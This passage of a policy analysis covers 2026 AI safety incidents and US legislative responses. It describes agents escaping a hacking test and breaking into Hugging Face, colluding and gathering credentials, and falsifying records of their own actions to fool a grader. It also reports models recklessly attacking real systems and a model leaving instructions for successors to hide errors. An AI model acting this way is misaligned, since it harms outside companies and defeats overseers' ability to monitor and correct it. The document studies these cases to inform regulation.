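A less alarming reading is that these were mistakes in setting up tests. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thought the attack on Hugging Face was "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's first three cases in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. If a company tells a model to attack something and assures it that there is no internet access, but leaves it connected, the company should not be surprised when the model attacks a real business. In July, Anthropic similarly described its cases as closer to an operational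 failure than an alignment failure, and thought the models had "arguably reasonably" believed that everything around them was simulated.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, and it now blamed two faults in the models themselves. These were "biased reasoning", a habit of reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

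Anthropic based the change on experiments with the record of the Mythos 5 case. Its researchers showed each result the model had received from the systems it was probing, out of context, to a separate copy of the same model. The copies judged that 79 percent of these results probably came from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that it was dealing with a real system in only about 1 percent of its actions. It could evidently recognize the real internet, but it mostly failed to do so once it had committed to a plan.

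The researchers then restarted the model from points shortly before it did harm and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to admit that real systems might be at stake, but it went ahead about as often as before. When they inserted a plain statement that the target was live on the public internet, it stopped trying to publish the malicious package there, though in 22 percent of these trials it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the method has a weakness, because a model that resumes from the middle of a bad plan may simply be continuing the earlier text.

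The steps Mythos 5 had already taken seem to have strongly affected whether it stopped. When reminded to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more steps since then. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to control an agent with a warning in its initial instructions, because the agent may take thousands of steps after reading them.

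In a simulated version of the test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how well those figures predict behavior outside a simulation. The internal research model originally stopped, but it kept attacking in most reruns, which makes the original result less reassuring than it first seemed.

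Anthropic's account is more believable than its July excuse because companies rarely publish findings this damaging to their own products. But its interests are mixed, because it cites the findings as a reason to slow frontier development across the industry, a policy Amodei publicly championed three days later.

An incident can result from both misconfiguration and recklessness. In Anthropic's cases, the open connection put real companies within reach, and the model's recklessness led it to attack them. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. Misconfiguration does not explain the British test, where the connection was intentional, or the case of OpenAI's agents, which had to find a previously unknown flaw to get out. Too little is known to say whether misconfiguration explains Meta's case. In a letter about that case published by her office (2026), Senator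 Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing and containment.

Ordinary customers were probably at less risk than the incidents suggest. OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into the company's infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main attacks, and it considers such behavior unlikely unless someone has told Claude to attack something. The danger was greatest inside the laboratories, where developers run their newest models with the fewest restraints. This supports the signers' request for scrutiny of models before companies use them internally.

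### Coxon, Benton and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in the second week of September, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

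Much of what Coxon said was a forecast that nobody can yet check, including his expectation that AI systems could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press but express fear in private, according to The Washington Times (2026). As a former colleague, he is a good witness to that fear, though it is only indirect evidence of the danger.

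Coxon reported very little wrongdoing. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He had worked there for only four months. The most concrete fact he offered was that models now detect when they are being tested, which he called "a daily fact of working with these AIs". That would make safety tests less informative, since a model may behave better when it detects a test.

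Coxon had little to gain from exaggerating, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. He could be sincere and still be wrong about the future.

Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Benton was still working for the company, which makes his endorsement more credible than a disgruntled former employee's would be. But it was short and general. It confirms that Coxon described the mood at Anthropic fairly, but adds no new incident, document or broken rule.

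Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science. His estimate that AI has a greater than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade drew the most attention. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. This matters more to a legislator because it describes the present and comes from one of the people responsible for producing the plan. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and said he was speaking only for himself, added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

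Hubinger's estimate is not unusual for the field. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Nolan, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question specified humans losing control. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. The survey and the July request show that the fear is widespread among people who know the technology, but their estimates may still be inaccurate, since researchers who share training, colleagues and assumptions may also share errors.

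Coxon's huge audience did not make his argument better than earlier ones. Lichtenberg points out that Jan Leike said nearly the same thing when he left OpenAI in 2024, in a statement that drew about 6 million views, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference in audience to public anger about data centers and part to the way opinions spread once many people visibly hold them. The summer had produced new evidence since those earlier warnings, and Marks cited it in support of his own concern.

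### Whistleblowers and the law

The signers call such people whistleblowers, as many journalists do, but the word usually has a narrower meaning in law. A whistleblower statute protects someone from employer retaliation for reporting a particular kind of violation or danger to a particular recipient, such as a regulator. Coxon left his job, addressed the public and alleged no specific breach of the law. Benton and Hubinger kept their jobs and posted their views on social media. Their statements may deserve as much attention as a formal complaint, but they would have given an agency little to investigate.

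This partly reflects a gap in the law. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A worker who reports a training run they think is dangerous but lawful may not be protected.

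California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Hubinger and Benton might qualify, though not for a post on X. Coxon, who worked on training models, might not have qualified.

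Federal law offers a few other routes, including securities law, which protects employees who report suspected violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nolan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI must disclose their risks to investors before selling shares to the public. An engineer who knew that a company had hidden a serious incident from investors could therefore have a protected complaint, but just thinking that the company was building something too dangerous would not be enough.

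In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. If such a law had been in force in June 2026, an OpenAI employee who disagreed with the decision to let the ExploitGym run continue could have told a federal official without risking dismissal. There is no evidence that anyone wanted to, but a report in such a case could have prevented harm.

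Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signers left whistleblower protections out of their minimum, but their demand on state laws would preserve the protections California already provides. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower advocates warned Thune, Schumer and the House leaders that federal preemption would threaten insiders at AI companies (Transparency International U.S., *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). If Congress displaced the state laws without replacing their protections, it could silence insiders whose warnings had helped persuade it to act.

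### From break-ins to extinction

The break-ins have already happened, and the developers failed to notice them. These failures would justify safety rules even if AI had no chance of ending human life. The signers also claim that the most advanced systems present "plausibly existential risks". That claim needs more evidence than these incidents provide.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to two long-held worries among people who fear extinction from AI. They worry that AI systems might seek access and resources because these are useful for almost any goal, and that many copies might cooperate against their developers' wishes. OpenAI found limited forms of both. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and other capabilities for the group. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent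 posted "GO". METR and Redwood Research found that agents had also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the records examined contained small, successful falsifications.

There is also evidence on the other side. The agents were trying to pass a test, and showed no sign of wanting to harm people or to survive beyond it. They falsified records mainly to fool an automated grader. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI shut the models down within days of understanding what was happening. In Anthropic's cases, the models pursued only the task they had been given.

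An extinction scenario would require systems that are far more capable, that pursue harmful goals over long periods and that people cannot switch off. None of the summer's incidents involved all three, but they weaken the assumption that developers could discover such a system in a safe environment before it did any damage. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The description is well supported, but whether this was the last warning depends on how quickly AI improves and how well companies respond, which no one can learn from the incident itself.

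### What came out after the letter

OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed government websites before the company paused training, and these cases became public within ten days of the letter. In late July, OpenAI had said that it had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. These cases may be consistent with that statement, since probing a website is much less serious than taking control of a company's servers. But they show how little the signers, or anyone outside OpenAI, could have known about the extent of the problem at the time of the letter.

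The disclosures strengthen the signers' argument for mandatory reporting and outside scrutiny. A senator who read all the companies' accounts on September 16 would still have had an incomplete list of incidents, with no way to know that it was incomplete. The pause also suggests that OpenAI did not think the improvements it had announced in August were sufficient. The new cases add little support to the claim about existential risk. An intrusion into a government website is politically more alarming than one at a technology company, but both are evidence of the same kind of failure.

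## Who should write the safety standards and enforce them

OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to notice their models breaking into other companies' computers, which is a good reason not to let developers set their own safety rules. It leaves open who should. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signers want "the government, not AI companies," to do it, and Congress could arrange that in four ways:

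- An agency writes technical standards.
- A law imposes a general duty, such as a duty of care, and courts interpret it.
- The government licenses private organizations to verify each company's safety plan.
- Developers choose their own precautions but pay for the harm their models cause.

The main difference between the proposals is who has to know what makes a model safe. Every pending bill will lapse in January, but new bills could reuse their designs. Senate Democrats, who take the majority that month, may make safety standards one of their first AI proposals, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

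### Agency rules

An agency can write a good technical standard only if its officials know, before an accident, what makes a model safe. That knowledge is still limited. Most of the bills that rely on an agency give it a narrower job than the signers wanted. The clearest exception is the Sanders bill, which would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write rules (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

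The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, covers one precaution, which is being able to shut off an AI model. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require developers to have a way to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Shutdown is a sensible thing to regulate because an inspector can check whether it works without knowing why a model misbehaves. The requirement would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year. Oddly, the department's standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary.

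Senator Mark Warner has introduced two bills that would let the government examine models before release. His July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts this with the voluntary review in Trump's June executive order. A board within NIST would determine which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to be covered, but it would otherwise write only best practices.

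Warner's September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, goes further. He introduced it with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release and incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases. Cruz's complaint that the bill gave a federal agency too much power suggests that the board would do more than advise. Two days after Cruz blocked the bill, Warner said he would keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

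A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Energy Department, which already runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the department would have 90 days to set up a program that tests the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, for dangerous behavior. A developer could not deploy such a model without complying and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill requires developers to take part in the testing, but a developer could apparently comply even if its model did badly.

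### Licensed verifiers

The *Frontier Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the bipartisan bills. It has three sponsors from each party, and the House sent it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Each large developer would write its own safety framework, and a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set the minimum a framework must contain. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their frameworks and their efforts to control risk were good enough. This top tier covers companies that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

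The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. If it recommended corrections, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether it considered that enough. All of this would apply to models that a company used only internally.

Supporters think this design suits a technology that changes quickly. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for not "baking detailed technical standards into law". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the bill would make licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious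 injuries, and only if they could prove willful misconduct. A verifier could lose its license for approving unsafe models, which would make it somewhat accountable, though not to the people harmed.

Even with licensing, the government would still need experts. Before granting a license, the under secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's standard. An official who could do this reliably would know almost enough to assess the models directly. The task is probably manageable, because the bill allows expert panels to advise on licenses and comparing several applicants' methods is easier than inventing one.

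The standard requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Taken literally, this allows a company to run a greater risk of mass death if it expects its model to cure more diseases. Most people accept some such trade-off for medicines, but bystanders cannot refuse a frontier model the way a patient can usually refuse a medicine. Two competent verifiers could also estimate the benefits very differently, and the company would choose which to hire.

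### General duties and liability

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an unpublished Senate draft that includes a duty of care. A general duty of this kind relies less on what officials know in advance and more on what judges can learn afterwards. Judges are not engineers, but they can hear experts from both sides and compare a company with its more careful competitors. They can also find that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although carrying radios was not yet customary.

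Hawley's plan leaves the precautions to developers, who know their models best, and uses the threat of liability to discourage carelessness. He told a Senate hearing on September 30 that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents, MeriTalk reports. On October 1 he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its terms. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Someone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either of them.

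This would fill the gap in current law that arises when a prosecutor can find no human who intended an agent's attack. The bill is narrower than Hawley's slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", because a developer that had taken reasonable precautions would not be liable for damage its agent still caused. A court would have to decide which precautions were reasonable. In effect, the bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent their agents from hacking, with prison as one of the penalties for breaching it.

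RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that the plan resembles making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away, and that it would hold the United States back against China. The comparison fits a criminal who uses an AI model to write a fraudulent email, but not July's attack, in which nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face. The objection about China is stronger, but a rule that punishes only unreasonable carelessness should place little burden on a careful developer.

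Contracts may weaken the plan's effect. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that one leading provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause does not normally stop an outside victim from suing the developer, but it might let the developer recover the damages from its customer, who had much less control over how the model behaved. Representative Lori Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

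Liability is weakest against the catastrophes that worry the signers most. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Murphy's answer is that executives should "face prison time", which may deter people whom a fine would not.

### A breach inside a developer's own test

The July attack is a good test of the bills because it began during the testing of an unreleased model, which regulation usually does not cover. Suppose a developer is measuring how well such a model can hack. Its agents escape from the test and break into another company, and the developer finds out days later. The table shows how each bill would apply to this case. It also includes the AI Incident Reporting Act, another of Moran's bills, which is described in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial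 intelligence*.

| Bill | Whom the developer must tell, and when | Who could order a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Commerce Department, within 72 hours | Commerce secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, within 15 days, unless the exclusion for testing applies | Homeland Security secretary, on the same condition |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, Schatz, Kim) | Federal government, within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases | Unclear |
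| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Nobody; reports are voluntary | Nobody before release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | No incident deadline | Nobody before deployment |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Commerce Department, within 7 days | Nobody |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Nobody | A judge, if an attorney general sues |

None of these deadlines would have made much difference once OpenAI understood what had happened, because it told the public the next day. A deadline that started from the June 27 security alert about an earlier run of the test might have mattered far more.

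Under the Frontier Act, loss of control of a model is reportable even if nobody is harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a close reading of the bill on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. If the June events counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report them by June 30, more than a week before the agents got back onto the internet and went on to attack Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and the staff on call in June, who saw no need to stop the test, might also have decided there was nothing to report. Congress could remove the doubt by making any unauthorized internet access during a test reportable.

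The Kill Switch Act probably does not cover July's attack. It applies to loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown and similar events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents broke out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a test with 898 set tasks and an automated grader is surely structured. The agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on that test. A judge might side with the government, but OpenAI would have had a respectable argument for not reporting anything. Homeland Security could not settle the question by rule, because the bill lets it change which companies and systems are covered but not which incidents.

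Whether the model has been released should matter less. The bill covers only companies that offer powerful AI systems to others, as OpenAI does, but a covered company's duties seem to extend to its unreleased systems too. A laboratory that had never offered its systems to others would not be covered, however capable its models were.

The text of the Kill Switch Act dates from July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its drafters could not have had the case in mind. But by August, Lieu was citing AI models' "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as the reason to pass it this year, in an interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal made a similar argument in September, citing swarms of rogue agents in a letter that Solender quotes, although their bill takes effect at deployment and OpenAI's agents escaped before deployment. Lieu could fix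 his bill by limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside their controlled environment.

Stopping the model would have been harder than reporting it. The Frontier Act lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use, which is the right kind of power for this case. But the secretary must first conclude that a catastrophe is imminent, and the bill uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft, 50 people and $1 billion. The argument for an order would again have depended on what the agents might do next. It was plausible in July but would have been weak on June 27, when an order could have prevented the attack.

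Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they could do it. The dispute would have been about its safeguards. OpenAI had isolated the agents, but it had also removed the usual restraints on the models and resumed testing after the June warning. Hugging Face might have had a good case, but the damages might have been modest, since its known losses were stolen data and the cost of rebuilding its systems.

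Neither the Frontier Act nor the Kill Switch Act would require developers to tell a company that their models had attacked it. Reports under the Frontier Act are confidential and go to the Commerce Department and any state attorneys general who have asked for them. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself, but two of the victims of Anthropic's models noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A duty to notify victims would be cheap and require no expertise in AI.

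### "Mandatory, binding, and enforceable"

The signers do not define "mandatory," "binding," or "enforceable," but each can have a distinct meaning. A rule is mandatory if a company cannot opt out of it, binding if someone else decides what the company must do, and enforceable if someone can punish violations.

The main provisions of nearly all the bills are mandatory. The weakest is Warner's July bill, which makes access mandatory but leaves incident reports voluntary. His September bill makes both mandatory.

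Few of the bills are binding in the way the signers want, because most of them regulate what companies must show the government. Moran's reporting bill sets no safety standard, and one of its supporters, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, praised it for not "dictating how companies innovate". Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and Warner's July bill both require a test but apparently set no pass mark. The Kill Switch Act sets a real requirement, but only for shutdowns. Hawley and Murphy's "reasonable safeguards" would bind a company only after a court had defined them. How well Warner's September bill works would depend on its board's powers.

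The Frontier Act falls in between. A company would write its own framework, but the government would set the minimum contents, and the company would break the law if it didn't follow the framework. It could change the framework as long as it kept the minimum contents and published its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. This is much better than a purely voluntary promise.

The bill's largest gap is that it does not clearly penalize a company that honestly reports it will do nothing about a correction a verifier recommended. A company could be fined only for failing to describe its response or for lying about it. The under secretary might close this gap by regulation, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it is unclear whether those rules would apply to developers or only to verifiers. The signers should ask for one more sentence making it a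 violation to leave a necessary correction undone.

Most of the bills have substantial penalties. The Frontier Act provides for fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company at the bottom of the act's top tier takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would hurt it, though a much larger company might treat it as a cost of business. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day and, if willful, bring up to ten years in prison. The Kill Switch Act sets maximum fines of $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million for violations of its emergency provisions. Fines under Warner's July bill start at $100,000 a day, and the company first gets a week to fix the problem, which is mild for a developer that has released a dangerous model without showing it to the NSA.

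By this measure, the Sanders bill meets the first demand most fully, but it also includes a pause and a permanent ban that most signers did not request. The Frontier Act comes closest among the bipartisan bills.

### Objections to government standards

One objection is that the government lacks the people to do this work. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, told Thune and Schumer on September 24 that AI was moving faster than Congress's "technical capacity" to evaluate it, according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. This partly supports the signers' approach, since an agency can hire specialists more easily than 535 legislators can become them, but the agency would need money to pay them. The House draft from June would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan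 ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about 3 percent of what the smallest developer in the Frontier Act's top tier spends on AI each year. The Frontier Act authorizes no money beyond a fee to cover the cost of registering developers, yet it gives the new under secretary only 180 days to write most of the rules.

A regulator does not have to match the companies' spending, because checking a safety plan costs less than building a model. Three outside investigators learned a great deal about the July attack in six days at OpenAI's offices. Supervising agents continuously would be harder. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents now do so much, so quickly, that detailed human supervision is often impossible and companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency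 After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). An agency would need similar tools or would have to rely on the companies' own.

The industry could also end up writing the rules through the agency. Warner's July bill makes this more likely by requiring the commerce secretary to appoint experts who work for AI developers to the NIST board. They would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that would "directly and materially benefit" them or their employers, but they might still support a weak practice that suited every company equally. The Frontier Act gives companies no board seats, but it requires developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate widely accepted industry practices, and six leading companies have just agreed at the White House to develop such practices together. The government has to learn from the companies because they know the most about their models, but it can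 hear their evidence in public and let only people who do not work for them vote.

Freedman argues that "freezing" perfect rules in place will not work. The Frontier Act partly meets this objection by requiring the under secretary to review the rules for frameworks every year, but it allows the under secretary only to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, not to lower them. As developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall below the computing threshold, and the regulator will be unable to lower it to cover them. The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by letting Homeland Security widen or narrow the act's coverage every year.

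The most serious objection is that officials could abuse these powers. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about the administration's "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models and its "opaque standards" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A month later, Warner proposed giving the government more power over those models. The two positions are less inconsistent than they seem, since the administration could act arbitrarily in June partly because no statute specified what it had to prove, how long an order could last or what it had to publish.

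The Frontier Act would set some of those limits. A final order to suspend a model would need written reasons and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to publish the order, with redactions if necessary, and tell Congress within three days. No official, including the president, could use any other process to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could evade this limit by giving a different reason, such as ordinary national security, but it would then have to defend that reason in court.

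However, the Frontier Act gives the secretary far too much power at the start. A provisional order can take effect before the secretary has made a formal finding, and it can last for up to 45 days. During that time the company can ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but no court can review the order unless the company claims that the law or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The June export controls, which many people thought arbitrary, kept Anthropic's models from the public for less than three weeks. Under the bill, a secretary with a grudge could keep a company's models from the public for twice as long before a judge could ask whether the danger was real. Congress should prefer the 72-hour limit in the August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is long enough to deal with an emergency.

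## Whether independent evaluation can do what the letter asks

A safety rule does little good if only the developer knows whether it has complied. The letter's signers want the law to require outsiders to examine a model before the developer releases it to customers or uses it internally. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave outside evaluators access, and their experience is the best evidence so far on whether such a requirement would work.

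### Models the public never sees

Much of the summer's trouble came from models that were not available to customers. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's four cases involved an internal research model. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim, but if the count is roughly right, the public had heard of only a small share of the incidents.

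METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release and that testing them just beforehand is not enough. A year later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. An agent that writes a developer's code may have access to systems that customers' agents cannot reach, perhaps including those that train its successors. In one worrying sign that OpenAI published, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

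Developers also use their unreleased models to speed up research. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, and employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews and is probably too high. Even a much smaller gain would mean that a model can speed up AI development without being released.

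A rule requiring evaluation before deployment is harder to apply to a company's internal use of a model than to a public release, because a product has a release date, while researchers can try out a model during training. An evaluation before internal use is still worth requiring, but evaluators would also need to return regularly to examine how the company runs its tests.

### What makes an evaluator independent

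Any company can call its evaluators independent, so a lawmaker could check the claim by asking who chooses and pays them, what they may see and publish, and what the company must do if they find a problem.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal.

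| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its findings, without prior approval; Anthropic may redact limited categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and results, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of a model from one large training run | Its findings; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
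| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, over six weeks | Findings on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, including during training | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The developers chose all of these evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Transluce is not taking money from OpenAI either, but OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi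 thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on invitations still has a reason to stay on good terms with its host. METR has nevertheless published criticism that must have been unwelcome to its hosts, so a group can evidently resist this pressure, at least if it has other sources of money.

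OpenAI's arrangements fall furthest short on access. In September Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce says it did not get it. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious omission. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving and let the test continue, and an evaluator would be more likely to learn of such a decision from staff messages than from a file the company had selected.

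OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. That is a reasonable excuse for a first attempt, but Anthropic had published more generous terms a month earlier. thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired regard the program as a retreat from Altman's promise. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the July attack, and OpenAI said it fired them over inappropriate sharing of information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right, its remaining employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an assessor.

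thezvi also notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The signers asked for auditing as well as evaluation. OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders study its models and some of its tests, which is useful, but nobody is auditing the company.

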